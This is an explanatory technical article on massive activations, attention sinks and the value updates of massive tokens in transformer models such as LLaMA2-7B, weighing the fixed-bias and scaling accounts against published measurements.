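# Value updates from massive-activation tokens in transformer attention

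## Attention, value updates and massive activations

Large language models compute with a vector of numbers for each token of the text (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark). In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, the median magnitude of these numbers is about 0.2, but the largest is about 2,600. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Mingjie Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "massive activations" for such large numbers. They occur at very few tokens, usually the first one and sometimes a full stop or a line break, and in the layers that follow, most of the model's attention goes to those tokens.

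Attention is the step in which a model mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones. The first word of a text receives a large share of attention even though it is rarely relevant to everything that follows, and this needs an explanation. Mingjie Sun and colleagues proposed that massive tokens, those with massive activations, add nearly the same vector to the attention output at every position and for every prompt. On this view they work as a hidden bias term, like b in y = Wx + b. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, argue instead that massive tokens matter because attention given to them shrinks the contribution of all other tokens. Both positions use the same short equation and disagree mostly about which of its terms matters.

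### From hidden state to attention output

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's hidden state is its vector between two layers. LLaMA2-7B has 32 layers, and its hidden states have 4,096 entries. A channel, or feature dimension, is a position in the hidden state, and an activation is a token's number in one channel.

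Each layer consists of an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on every token separately. Neither block replaces the hidden state h. It computes an update F and adds it:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + F(\text{RMSNorm}(h))$$

Whatever a block adds therefore stays in the hidden state until some later block adds its opposite.

RMSNorm is the normalization step. It divides every entry of the hidden state by the root mean square of all d entries, and then multiplies each channel by a learned constant:

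$$\text{RMSNorm}(h)_j = \frac{h_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_m h_m^2}}\; w_j$$

If we ignore the learned constants, all hidden states have the same length after this step, so an activation of 2,600 never enters the attention computation at that size. Its effect depends on its size relative to the rest of its vector. The original transformer normalized after each block, and *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, still presents that arrangement as standard. The Llama models, and the many open models that follow their design, normalize before each block.

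An attention block contains several heads that run side by side, 32 of them in each layer of LLaMA2-7B. Every head has its own weight matrices, which turn a token's normalized hidden state into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys settle how much each token counts, and values are the material that the head mixes. For a querying token at position k and another token at position i, the head first computes a score:

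$$a_{k,i} = \frac{\text{query}_k \cdot \text{key}_i}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in a query or key, 128 in LLaMA2-7B. A causal mask then removes every score for a token later than k, because a model that learns to predict the next token must not have access to it. The softmax function converts the remaining scores into attention weights:

$$p_{k,i} = \frac{e^{a_{k,i}}}{\sum_{j \le k} e^{a_{k,j}}}$$

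Scores of 4, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The weights are always positive and always sum to 1, so a head cannot attend to nothing. The first token of a text has no predecessors, so all of its attention goes to itself.

The output of the head at position k is the weighted sum of the value vectors $v_i$:

$$o_k = \sum_{i \le k} p_{k,i}\, v_i$$

Llama models also rotate queries and keys, but not values, by an angle that depends on the token's position. Finally, the block joins the outputs of all heads and multiplies them by an output projection matrix, which brings the result back to 4,096 entries. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, write the same operation as a sum in which each head's output passes through its own slice of that matrix. Because the operation is linear, if $o_k$ is split into parts, the projected parts add up to the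 projection of $o_k$. Mingjie Sun and colleagues make their split before the projection.

This is the standard attention used in the Llama 2 and 3 models, and most of the evidence on massive activations comes from models that use it. Some newer models modify it. Fu and colleagues describe GPT-OSS, which adds a learned term to the softmax denominator, and Qwen3-Next, which multiplies each head's output by a separate gate.

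### Massive activations: definition, size and location

Mingjie Sun and colleagues offer what they themselves call a loose definition. An activation is massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least, or around, 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state, where "hidden state" means the vectors of all tokens at one layer taken together. Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, turned this into a strict rule for a larger set of models:

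$$\max|h| > 100 \quad\text{and}\quad \max|h| \ge 1000 \times \text{median}|h|$$

The word "around" affects only borderline cases. In the LLaMA2-7B example of Mingjie Sun and colleagues, the fifth-largest activation is 156.9, nearly 800 times the median, and they do not count it as massive. Massive activations are usually much larger than the next largest activation, as the figures for three of their models show.

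| Model | Largest | Second | Third | Fourth | Median | Spike channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 477 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51 | 50.5 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,014.5 | 467.8 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 |

The terms "spike channel" and "spike token" (for a massive token) come from *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* by Shangwen Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026). (The 2024 and 2026 papers have different first authors.) A model's spike channels are the same whatever the text. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur in channels 1415 and 2533, and a short prompt produces at most four of these among roughly 40,000 activations.

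The values of massive activations also vary little from one text to the next. Over 100 sequences, Mingjie Sun and colleagues measured a mean of 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0 for the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B, and a mean of −1,507.0 with a standard deviation of 83.0 for the second largest. Both deviations are about 5.5 percent of the mean's magnitude, and in LLaMA2-13B they are close to 1 percent. Ordinary activations have standard deviations larger than their means. In LLaMA2-7B, the activation of median magnitude averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

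The size of massive activations varies widely between models. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports values of about 400 in the small LLaMA-3.2-1B and over 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B. Activations in Gemma-3, a Google model family, can exceed 65,536 and so overflow the 16-bit number format commonly used to run such models. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in all but one of the eighteen models they tested. The exception, OLMo-2-7B, shows that transformers don't necessarily develop them.

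Across layers, massive activations rise suddenly, plateau, and then fall suddenly. In LLaMA2-7B, they first appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. Shangwen Sun and colleagues traced the rise and fall to particular blocks, counting two blocks per layer. Block 4, the feed-forward block of layer 2, adds the huge values, and block 62, the feed-forward block of layer 31, cancels them by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The blocks in between typically contribute 100 to 1,000 times less to the spike channels, which is why the plateau is so flat. Mao and colleagues found that massive activations in LLaMA-3.2-1B also originate in the feed-forward block of the second layer.

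Which tokens become massive depends on the model. Mingjie Sun and colleagues sort the models they examined into three groups:

| Tokens with massive activations | Models |
|---|---|
| Starting token only | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 |
| Starting token and the first full stop or line break | LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-7B-Chat |
| Starting token, delimiters, and some words with little meaning ("and", "of", "from") | LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B, Phi-2 |

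The starting token is by far the most reliable case, almost regardless of its meaning. Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested every token in a model's vocabulary in first position. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of 32,000 became massive tokens there, and the share was at least 98 percent in all seven models they tested. The same tokens rarely became massive at later positions.

Many models place a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before every prompt. Mingjie Sun and colleagues left it out in their main experiments, so their "starting token" is an ordinary word. When they included it, the massive activations of LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B stayed in the same locations, but some of those in Mixtral-8x7B moved to the BOS token. Owen and colleagues object that leaving it out may not match how most models are trained and used, and they tested every model both with and without it.

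Massive activations also differ from outlier features, which Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) studied because they interfere with quantization, or storing a model's numbers in fewer bits. An outlier feature is a channel that is large at many tokens, while a massive activation is a single number at one token in one channel. The sizes differ as well. *LLM.int8()* sets the threshold for an outlier feature at a magnitude of 6, in more than 25 percent of layers and at more than 6 percent of tokens. Mingjie Sun and colleagues applied this definition, requiring it to hold on more than 90 of 100 sequences, and found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which was a spike channel.

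### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its relevance. Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues described the phenomenon in 2023 for the first token of a text. Su and colleagues require both high attention and irrelevance, so a token that receives much attention because it is informative is not a sink. The usual explanation is that the softmax forces attention weights to sum to 1 even when no earlier token is relevant to the querying token, so the surplus goes to a token that does little harm.

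Researchers count sinks in different ways, which affects what they find. Su and colleagues give a rule that counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives exceeds a set multiple of the average over tokens, which earlier work set at 1,000. The attention weights from each querying token sum to 1, so the average total received is also 1, and no prompt of 1,000 tokens or fewer can contain a sink at that threshold. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) uses a measure that works at any length. For each head, it averages the attention weight on a token over all querying positions, then reports the share of heads in which this average exceeds a chosen threshold.

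Attention concentrates strongly on the first token. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that this token receives 0.708 of the attention in LLaMA-3.1-8B on educational web text, averaged over all layers, heads and positions.

Massive tokens, which are defined by their hidden states, mostly coincide with attention sinks, which are defined by the attention they receive. Mingjie Sun and colleagues compared attention before and after massive activations appear in LLaMA2-7B. From layer 3 onward, directly after the layer that produces the massive activations, attention concentrates on the prompt's two massive tokens. In these layers, scores between ordinary tokens tend to be negative, while scores for the massive tokens are slightly positive. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so this modest gap is enough to give the massive tokens most of the attention weight. Sinks can also occur without massive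 activations. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained models in which sinks persisted after the massive activations had largely disappeared.

### Splitting the attention output

Let S be the set of massive tokens in a prompt. (Mingjie Sun and colleagues write this set as C, a letter that Shangwen Sun and colleagues use for the spike channels.) The output of a head at position k then falls into two parts:

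$$o_k = \sum_{i \in S} p_{k,i}\, v_i \;+\; \sum_{i \notin S} p_{k,i}\, v_i$$

The left-hand sum is the value update from the massive tokens, which is constant according to the fixed-bias account. The causal mask limits the sum to massive tokens at or before position k. Mingjie Sun and colleagues gave LLaMA2-7B the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", for which S contains "Summer" and the first full stop. At "warm", the value update comes only from "Summer", and from the first full stop onward it comes from both tokens.

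The split becomes more telling with a single massive token. Call its value vector $v_s$ and its attention weight at position k simply p. The other tokens share the remaining weight 1 − p. Dividing each of their weights by 1 − p gives weights that sum to 1 again, and with these one can form an ordinary weighted average of their value vectors, $\bar v_k$. The output is then

$$o_k = p\, v_s + (1-p)\, \bar v_k, \qquad \bar v_k = \sum_{i \ne s} \frac{p_{k,i}}{1-p}\, v_i$$

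This is exact for every head with standard attention. Cunningham and Muça Cirone derive it for the BOS token. Fu and colleagues get only the right-hand term because they take the sink's value vector to be close to zero.

For example, suppose value vectors have two entries and the massive token's is (0, 1). Two ordinary tokens have value vectors (12, 0) and (4, 0), and they split the remaining attention weight three to one. Their weighted average $\bar v_k$ is then (10, 0) for any p.

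| Weight p on the massive token | Value update from the massive token | Contribution of the ordinary tokens | Attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0, 0.2) | (8, 0) | (8, 0.2) |
| 0.95 | (0, 0.95) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.95) |

As p rises, the massive token's contribution to the second entry grows from 0.2 to 0.95, while the ordinary tokens' contribution to the first entry shrinks from 8 to 0.5. The ordinary tokens' value vectors and their weights relative to each other have not changed. Their contribution shrinks by a factor of 16 because 1 − p falls from 0.8 to 0.05. In a real head the vectors are seldom at right angles, so both effects show up in the same entries and are harder to tell apart.

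The fixed-bias account holds that the term $p\,v_s$ is a constant vector. The scaling account concerns the factor 1 − p, which Fu and colleagues treat as a gate that almost switches a head off when p is near 1 and leaves it fully on when p is near 0. The equation allows both effects at once, but it links them. For a given $v_s$, the value update stays constant across positions only if p does, and then 1 − p is also constant and no longer responds to context. The exception is a very short $v_s$, for which the update hardly changes with p, mainly because it is always close to zero. Only measurement can show whether such a small vector has any effect as a bias.

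With several massive tokens, the same equation holds if p is their combined attention weight and $v_s$ is the weighted average of their value vectors. That average could shift when attention moves from one massive token to another, but it shifts little if their value vectors are alike. Normalization tends to make them alike because the spike channels dominate the normalized vector.

### Three senses of "identical"

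A statement that value updates are "identical" or "constant" can mean three things, each of which makes different demands on the model.

Within one prompt, a head computes the value vector of a massive token once, and every later position uses that vector. With one massive token, $v_s$ is therefore the same for all querying positions, and the claim holds to the extent that the attention weight p hardly varies between them or $v_s$ is short. In the numerical example, two positions with weights of 0.2 and 0.95 receive updates that differ almost fivefold.

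Across prompts in one layer, the value vector might change as well as the attention weight, because one text begins with "Summer" and another with "Did". For the updates to match, the layer must produce nearly the same value vector from different first words, and the attention weights must be similar across texts.

Each layer has its own value matrices, so even an identical hidden state would yield different value vectors in layers 3 and 15. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations in channels 1415 and 2533 stay nearly constant between layers 2 and 30, but they are part of the hidden state, which is the input to attention. The value updates computed from that input do not stay constant as a result.

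Mingjie Sun and colleagues describe the value updates in LLaMA2-7B as nearly identical across tokens and strikingly similar across inputs within the same layer. Their evidence is a set of plots for a handful of prompts. They do not claim that the updates are similar across layers, and the comparison with a bias term does not require this, since each layer of an ordinary neural network also has its own bias vector.

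## What the architecture makes constant

A layer's value matrix and normalization constants are fixed after training, so a massive token's value vector can differ between prompts only if its hidden state differs. After normalization, the hidden states of massive tokens hardly vary between prompts, unlike those of ordinary tokens, which vary a great deal. The explanation starts with the feed-forward block that makes these tokens massive.

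### How a feed-forward block creates massive activations

Shangwen Sun and colleagues use "step-up block" for a block that adds the huge values and "step-down block" for one that cancels them. They give attention blocks odd numbers and feed-forward blocks even numbers, so block 14 is the feed-forward block of layer 7.

| Model | Layers | Step-up blocks | Step-down blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | 4 | 62 |
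| LLaMA2-13B | 40 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 14 | 79 |

All the step-up blocks are feed-forward blocks, but four of the six models cancel the activations partly or wholly in an attention block. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that massive activations emerge between layers 2 and 7 in all ten models they examined. Their results agree with the table for the two models in both, with the activations emerging in layer 4 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 7 of Qwen3-8B. The "single layer" in their title is slightly too strong for Qwen2.5-7B, where block 10, in layer 5, also adds to the activations.

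In Llama-style models, the feed-forward block takes the normalized hidden state, here called x, and multiplies it by two matrices, "gate" and "up". In LLaMA2-7B each of these produces 11,008 numbers. The block applies a function called SiLU to the gate numbers, multiplies the two sets entry by entry, and brings the result back to 4,096 channels with a "down" matrix:

$$F(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

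SiLU(z) is close to z when z is large and positive. Shangwen Sun and colleagues ran LLaMA2-7B on 1,024 random sentences and found that, for massive tokens in the step-up and step-down blocks, SiLU changes neither the direction nor the length of its input by much. It then drops out of the formula, and each output channel k becomes a sum of products of two linear functions of x. With $g_i$ and $u_i$ for the i-th rows of the gate and up matrices, this is

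$$F(x)_k \approx \sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\,(g_i\cdot x)(u_i\cdot x) = x^\top S_k\, x$$

where $S_k$ is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights. Any such quadratic form is a sum of terms λ(s·x)², one for each eigenvector s of the matrix and its eigenvalue λ. In most channels many eigenvalues have similar sizes. In the spike channels a single eigenvalue is far larger than the rest, so one term is enough:

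$$F(x)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s\cdot x)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\,\cos^2\theta$$

Here θ is the angle between x and s. The last step holds because s has length 1 and a normalized vector has length √d. The learned constants of RMSNorm do not affect this, because the derivation absorbs them into the gate and up matrices. The published formula ends in λ√d cos θ, which must be a slip, because the line before it is a square and the square of √d cos θ is d cos²θ. With d = 4,096, the published formula would understate the output at full alignment by a factor of 64. It would also allow an activation to change sign when x points opposite to s, which a square does not.

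The block's output therefore depends heavily on the vector's direction. For a vector in a random direction, cos²θ is 1/4,096 on average, which gives an output of about λ. Full alignment gives 4,096 times λ, so an eigenvalue of about 0.62 would be enough to produce 2,557, the average value of the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B.

Shangwen Sun and colleagues also found that a model's spike channels share nearly the same eigenvector s. A token that aligns with s activates them all together, in proportion to their eigenvalues. Two measurements by Mingjie Sun and colleagues fit this well. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest activations both vary by 5.5 percent of their mean, as expected if both scale with the same cos²θ. Of the four massive activations in their example, the largest two have a ratio of 1.69 and the other two a ratio of 1.68. The largest two have opposite signs, which suggests that they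 are the two spike channels of one token and that the smaller pair belongs to the other token.

Massive activations do not require the quadratic form that describes Llama-style blocks, since GPT-2 develops them with a simpler feed-forward block. Some of the amplification also comes from outside the feed-forward weights. In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues found that the normalization step before the feed-forward block of layer 7 makes the first token's vector much longer than those of other tokens, because the vector's entries are concentrated in channels with large learned constants. When they removed that step, the massive activations became much smaller but persisted. When they removed the feed-forward block instead, large activations still appeared in intermediate layers and then faded. The feed-forward block apparently sustains them, although earlier parts of the network already single out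 the first token.

### What normalization leaves of a massive token

Suppose a massive token has activations of 2,500 and −1,500 in its two spike channels and a magnitude of 0.2 in each of the other 4,094. The spike channels contribute 2,500² + 1,500² = 8,500,000 to the sum of squares, and the others contribute 4,094 × 0.2² ≈ 164. The whole vector is about 2,915.5 long. The part outside the spike channels has a length of 12.8, or 0.4 percent of the whole vector's length.

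RMSNorm divides each token's vector by its root mean square, which is 2,915.5/64 ≈ 45.6 for this token and 0.2 for an ordinary token with a magnitude of 0.2 in every channel.

| Channel | Before normalization | After normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Massive token, larger spike | 2,500 | 54.9 |
| Massive token, smaller spike | −1,500 | −32.9 |
| Massive token, any other channel | 0.2 | 0.0044 |
| Ordinary token, any channel | 0.2 | 1 |

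Any information about the word or its context in a massive token's other channels enters attention about 230 times weaker than the same information in an ordinary token. Mingjie Sun and colleagues describe the result in layer 3 of LLaMA2-7B as a sparse vector with two distinct non-zero elements. They found a similar collapse in Phi-2, which uses standard layer normalization instead of RMSNorm.

The step-up block makes the directions of massive tokens alike by adding the same two huge entries in the same proportion. Two tokens with the spikes above have a cosine similarity of 0.99998 if their other channels are unrelated, and 0.99996 even if those channels are exactly opposite. Before its learned constants are applied, RMSNorm only rescales each vector, which removes differences in length without changing direction. In the LLaMA2-7B example, one token's spikes are more than three times as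 large as the other's before normalization and almost equal to them afterward. Normalization also removes the 5.5 percent variation between texts, to the extent that both channels share it.

Measurements support this. Shangwen Sun and colleagues compared the hidden states of massive tokens in LLaMA2-7B before and after the step-up block. Before it, they point in various directions, and after it, the cosine similarities between them are close to 1.0. In *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much each channel of the normalized vector varies over 64 text samples. For massive tokens in LLaMA2-7B, the variance was about 0.0001 or less in every layer between the step-up and step-down blocks, against about 1 for ordinary tokens. A variance of 0.0001 in each of 4,096 channels amounts to a typical deviation of 0.64 for a vector of length 64, or 1 percent.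 This is a little more than the 0.4 percent in the example, which used the median activation of 0.2 for the other channels. A few larger channels can raise that figure. Adding one at 45.7, the tenth-largest activation in the hidden state that Mingjie Sun and colleagues tabulated, would raise it to 1.6 percent. The other channels also hold a larger share of the length when the spikes are smaller. For the token with activations of 802 and 477, they would hold 1.4 percent.

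Massive tokens in the same model can have different vectors. Chen and colleagues allow for several typical vectors per model, which they call templates. LLaMA2-7B has two nearly identical templates, but the three in Mistral-7B-v0.3 differ visibly in their secondary channels and spike sizes. In Mistral, shifting attention between massive tokens can therefore change their combined value update.

### The first token and the causal mask

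For the first token there is a separate argument, which requires neither massive activations nor normalization. Because the mask lets this token attend only to itself, the output of every head is the token's own value vector, and the attention block reduces to a fixed linear map, as Shangwen Sun and colleagues point out. With $x_1$ for the normalized state of the first token and h for the head,

$$F_{\text{attn}}(x_1) = \sum_{h} W_O^{(h)}\, W_V^{(h)}\, x_1$$

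The feed-forward block doesn't use any other token either, so at every layer the first token's hidden state depends only on which token it is.

If a model places the same BOS token before every prompt, the causal mask keeps that token's value vector in a given layer and head the same each time, apart from rounding errors. Only the attention weight $p$ in the value update $p\,v_s$ can then vary. This holds in every layer, including those after the step-down block, and it would also hold in a model without massive activations. The constant value vector is therefore not evidence that massive activations exist to supply a bias.

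Without a BOS token, the first token is an ordinary word, and the mask guarantees less. LLaMA2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each head can produce at most 32,000 different value vectors for the first position. Whether these resemble each other depends on the step-up block. Over 98 percent of vocabulary items develop massive activations in first position, so almost all possible first words end up with the same two or three dominant channels. Shangwen Sun and colleagues report that most of the exceptions are rare characters from scripts with little training text, whose embeddings (their vectors before the first layer) have stayed close to their random starting values.

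In their explanation, the fixed linear map also causes first tokens to become massive, because it steers the hidden state toward s, the direction that the step-up block amplifies. But a fixed map can still send different words in different directions, so the mask alone does not imply that nearly all words arrive close enough to s. The vocabulary test establishes that they do, which is a property of the trained weights.

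### The attention weight remains free

The near-constant input of a massive token also gives it a near-constant key, but the attention weight depends on the queries of ordinary tokens as well. Chen and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B these queries align with the massive token's key quite consistently. Their cosine similarity with it averages about 0.50 and stays near that value through the layers where massive activations persist, compared with about −0.20 between ordinary queries and ordinary keys.

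The rotation of queries and keys by position could disrupt this alignment. Llama models split the 128 entries of a query or key into 64 pairs and rotate each pair at its own speed. In about 80 percent of cases, the two channels that contribute most to a massive token's score form one such pair, typically a slow one around the 55th. With LLaMA2's standard settings, this pair turns by about 21 degrees over 1,000 tokens and by 86 degrees over the model's full context of 4,096. The score therefore changes slowly with distance, but the change adds up over a long text.

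Small differences in score matter because the softmax exponentiates them. If a massive token receives a weight of 0.70 at one position, then at another position where its score is 1 higher and all other scores are the same, its weight is 0.86 and its value update is 23 percent larger.

### Full stops and line breaks

The hidden state of a full stop in the middle of a text can, in principle, depend on every token before it. Shangwen Sun and colleagues explain in three steps how delimiters still come to resemble the first token.

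Delimiter embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the vector of learned constants in the early RMSNorm steps, so multiplying by those constants makes a delimiter's normalized vector unusually long. Its query and key are then also long, and in several early heads the token gives most of its attention to itself, whatever precedes it. This behavior is called "self-sinking". As a result, the delimiter goes through nearly the same linear map as a first token and ends up near the direction s, and the step-up block amplifies it.

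This argument is approximate, unlike the mask argument. A delimiter that attends to earlier tokens in the early layers picks up some context, which can still affect how well the delimiter aligns with s. The step-up block and normalization then remove most of the difference, so a delimiter's value vector is approximately constant only because of the collapse described above. How much context can enter before the step-up block varies by model, since only two attention blocks precede it in LLaMA2-7B, while seven do in Qwen3-8B.

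A token's attention to itself also cannot fully explain its massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, only the first full stop or line break develops them, although later ones start from the same embedding. Perhaps a later delimiter attends less to itself because it also attends to the earlier one, which has a similar key.

### Why value updates still differ between layers

Once the normalized vector has only two sizeable entries, the matrix multiplication that produces the value vector becomes very simple. Call the spike channels a and b. Let $c_a$ and $c_b$ be the corresponding columns of the value matrix and $w_a$ and $w_b$ the learned constants of the normalization step. With the numbers of the example,

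$$v_s \approx 54.9\, w_a\, c_a \;-\; 32.9\, w_b\, c_b$$

The coefficients 54.9 and −32.9 stay roughly the same along the plateau. Each layer has its own constants and columns, which the architecture does not tie to those of other layers, so the value vector changes with depth even where the token's representation does not.

Shi and colleagues studied the first token's hidden state in Qwen3-4B, which does not place a BOS token before the text. After massive activations emerge in layer 7, the hidden state's norm stays stable through the middle layers, and its activation pattern looks similar from layer to layer. The cosine similarity between the first tokens of several inputs from different tasks also hardly changes after layer 7. They present these results as plots for a handful of inputs.

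A further test varied the task and the length of the input, from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000, and massive activations always emerged in the same layer. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the first token has no access to the rest of the text, so neither the length nor the subject of an input can affect its hidden state. The test is informative only when it compares inputs that begin with different tokens.

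The stability does not always last to the end of the network. In LLaMA2-7B, Chen and colleagues found that the variance of massive tokens jumps to the level of ordinary tokens right after the step-down block. Shi and colleagues report that the first token in their models develops massive activations again in the last two layers, but they do not explain why. The learned constants also differ across layers. When they are included, the massive token's normalized vector keeps growing after emergence in Llama-3.1 and Mistral, whereas in Qwen3 it peaks sharply in the emergence layer.

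### The weak point: what the value matrix does to the spike channels

The derivation so far shows that the vector entering the value matrix is nearly constant. It is tempting to conclude that the value vector is nearly constant to the same degree, but this does not follow. Split the normalized vector into a part b that all massive tokens share and a small token-specific remainder e, and write M for the value matrix with the learned constants included. Then

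$$v_s = M b + M e$$

In the example, e is at most 0.4 percent as long as b. If M stretches both by the same factor, the token-specific part of the value vector is also at most 0.4 percent as long as the shared part. If M shrinks the shared part ten times more than the token-specific part, the limit rises to 4 percent. At a hundred times more, it rises to 44 percent, and the value vector would no longer be nearly the same for every first word.

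Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the learned constants can change a vector's direction by rescaling each channel separately, but argue that the effect is small here because most of the vector already lies in a few dominant channels. This is correct unless the constants for those channels are very small, and one of their own experiments suggests that they may be. In the massive token's attention input, zeroing the 70 percent of channels with the largest constants barely changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy, while zeroing those with the largest activations reduced it to nearly chance. The most likely explanation is that the spike channels are among the 30 percent with the smallest constants.

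There is more direct evidence for LLaMA2-7B. Chen and colleagues decomposed its value matrix, including the learned constants, into input directions ordered by how strongly the matrix stretches them. The length of ordinary tokens is spread over all directions, but in every layer where massive activations persist, nearly all the length of massive tokens lies in directions that the matrix shrinks almost to zero. This makes their value vectors short and gives the remainder more relative weight.

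The token-specific share of the resulting value vector is unknown. The variance of the input and the alignment with the shrinking directions are separate measurements, and neither gives this share. One could find it by computing $v_s$ for many different first words in each head and comparing the spread with the average. That test would have to exclude the BOS token, whose spread is zero by construction.

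The remainder is also small in absolute terms. If M treats it like ordinary content, a deviation of 1 percent in the input produces about 1 percent of the length of an ordinary token's value vector. A high attention weight increases the remainder's share of the output, but at p = 0.95 it would still contribute only 0.0095 of an ordinary value vector, while the ordinary tokens together contribute up to 0.05, about five times as much. Chen and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on whether a variation of this size matters to the model. They replaced the keys and values of massive tokens with fixed averages from 64 sequences and measured perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts a text. In LLaMA2-7B, perplexity rose from 5.47 to 5.48 and average accuracy on eight reasoning tasks stayed at 62.44 percent. In Mistral-7B-v0.3, perplexity rose from 5.32 to 5.35 and accuracy fell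 from 66.89 to 65.84 percent.

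## Observing value updates across positions, prompts and layers

The plots supporting the fixed-bias account all come from LLaMA2-7B. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* includes one in its main text and three in its appendix. Mingjie Sun and colleagues computed the value updates directly, so the plots reflect both the value matrix and the attention weights, either of which could make the updates vary.

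### The plots from LLaMA2-7B

The main plot uses the prompt "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", where S consists of "Summer" and the first full stop. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that the updates from S were nearly identical at every token.

This similarity is informative because the tokens contributing to the update change along the prompt. "Summer" can attend only to itself, so in every head its update is its own full value vector. The next two words give "Summer" a weight below 1, and from the full stop onward the update also includes the full stop's value vector. The updates can match at all these positions only if the massive tokens together receive nearly all the attention in the heads that matter most and have similar value vectors.

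The appendix adds four prompts. Three consist of a question, a line break and a short sentence: "Are you cold?" with "Grab a jacket.", "Will it snow?" with "Check the forecast.", and "Did she call?" with "I missed it." The fourth is "I am doing well. Thank you for asking." For each prompt, Mingjie Sun and colleagues plotted the value updates in layers 3, 15 and 30, using only the text after both massive tokens, which is three or four words and a full stop. Within each layer, they found the updates remarkably similar across the four prompts.

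This is a fair test in some respects. The prompts have no BOS token and start with four different words, so the causal mask does not guarantee a common value vector. The second massive token is a line break in three prompts and a full stop in the fourth. The layers come from the start, middle and end of the plateau.

Still, the plots show only that, in one model, value updates within a layer look alike at nearby positions and across a few short texts. Without a similarity statistic, readers have to judge by eye whether two updates differ by 2 percent or by 10. The plots also lack a baseline showing how similar the updates from an equal number of ordinary tokens would look. The appendix plots each layer separately and does not compare the layers.

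The shortness of the prompts matters for two reasons. The rotation of queries and keys by position, which adds up over a long text, has almost no effect over ten tokens. A longer text also has more tokens competing for attention. If n ordinary tokens all have a score that is lower than the massive token's by g, its weight is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + n\,e^{-g}}$$

With the same gap in attention logits, the first token gets a weight of 0.95 against 8 ordinary tokens but only 0.16 against 800. In trained models, the first token still receives most of the attention in long texts, so its weight does not fall this far, but it need not stay exactly the same.

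Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) point out in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* that attention weights depend on absolute position even if the scores depend only on the distance between tokens, because the softmax denominator gains a term with every position. The denominator levels off if attention to distant tokens falls fast enough. The researchers found that traces of absolute position in attention were strongest over the first five tokens and small after about 25. The 2024 prompts lie within this early range, so they are a demanding test of similarity between neighboring positions, but they are too short to show slow drift over thousands of tokens.

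### Attention weights from 20 to 95 percent

Attention weights look less uniform on longer texts. In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied LLaMA2-7B on 100 sequences of 2,048 tokens. They report that attention to outlier tokens, which are mostly the same as massive-activation tokens, varies from 20 to 95 percent across heads and tokens. This suggested to them that these tokens may act as a bias that changes with context, and they later retrained GPT-2 to test that idea against others.

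The range does not by itself contradict a constant update, because it pools several kinds of variation. If one head always gives the massive token 20 percent of its attention and another always gives it 95 percent, each head adds its own constant vector, and the sum is constant too. Only variation within a head, between positions or between prompts, counts against the fixed-bias account.

An and colleagues measured attention in a way that makes these hard to separate. They added up the attention a token receives from all positions in a sequence, then computed the mean, upper limit and lower limit of the totals for different heads across layers. The totals cannot show how attention varies between positions. When they first describe the plot, they mention variation between heads and layers. They mention "tokens" only later, when they state their hypothesis.

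Their threshold supports the same conclusion. A token counts as an attention outlier if its total attention exceeds 1,000 times the average, which is 49 percent of all attention in a sequence of 2,048 tokens. A token with 20 percent would not qualify, so the low end of the range presumably comes from heads that attend less to a token that qualified elsewhere. The range is therefore good evidence that heads differ, but weaker evidence that the same head changes with context.

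### How varying weights can look constant

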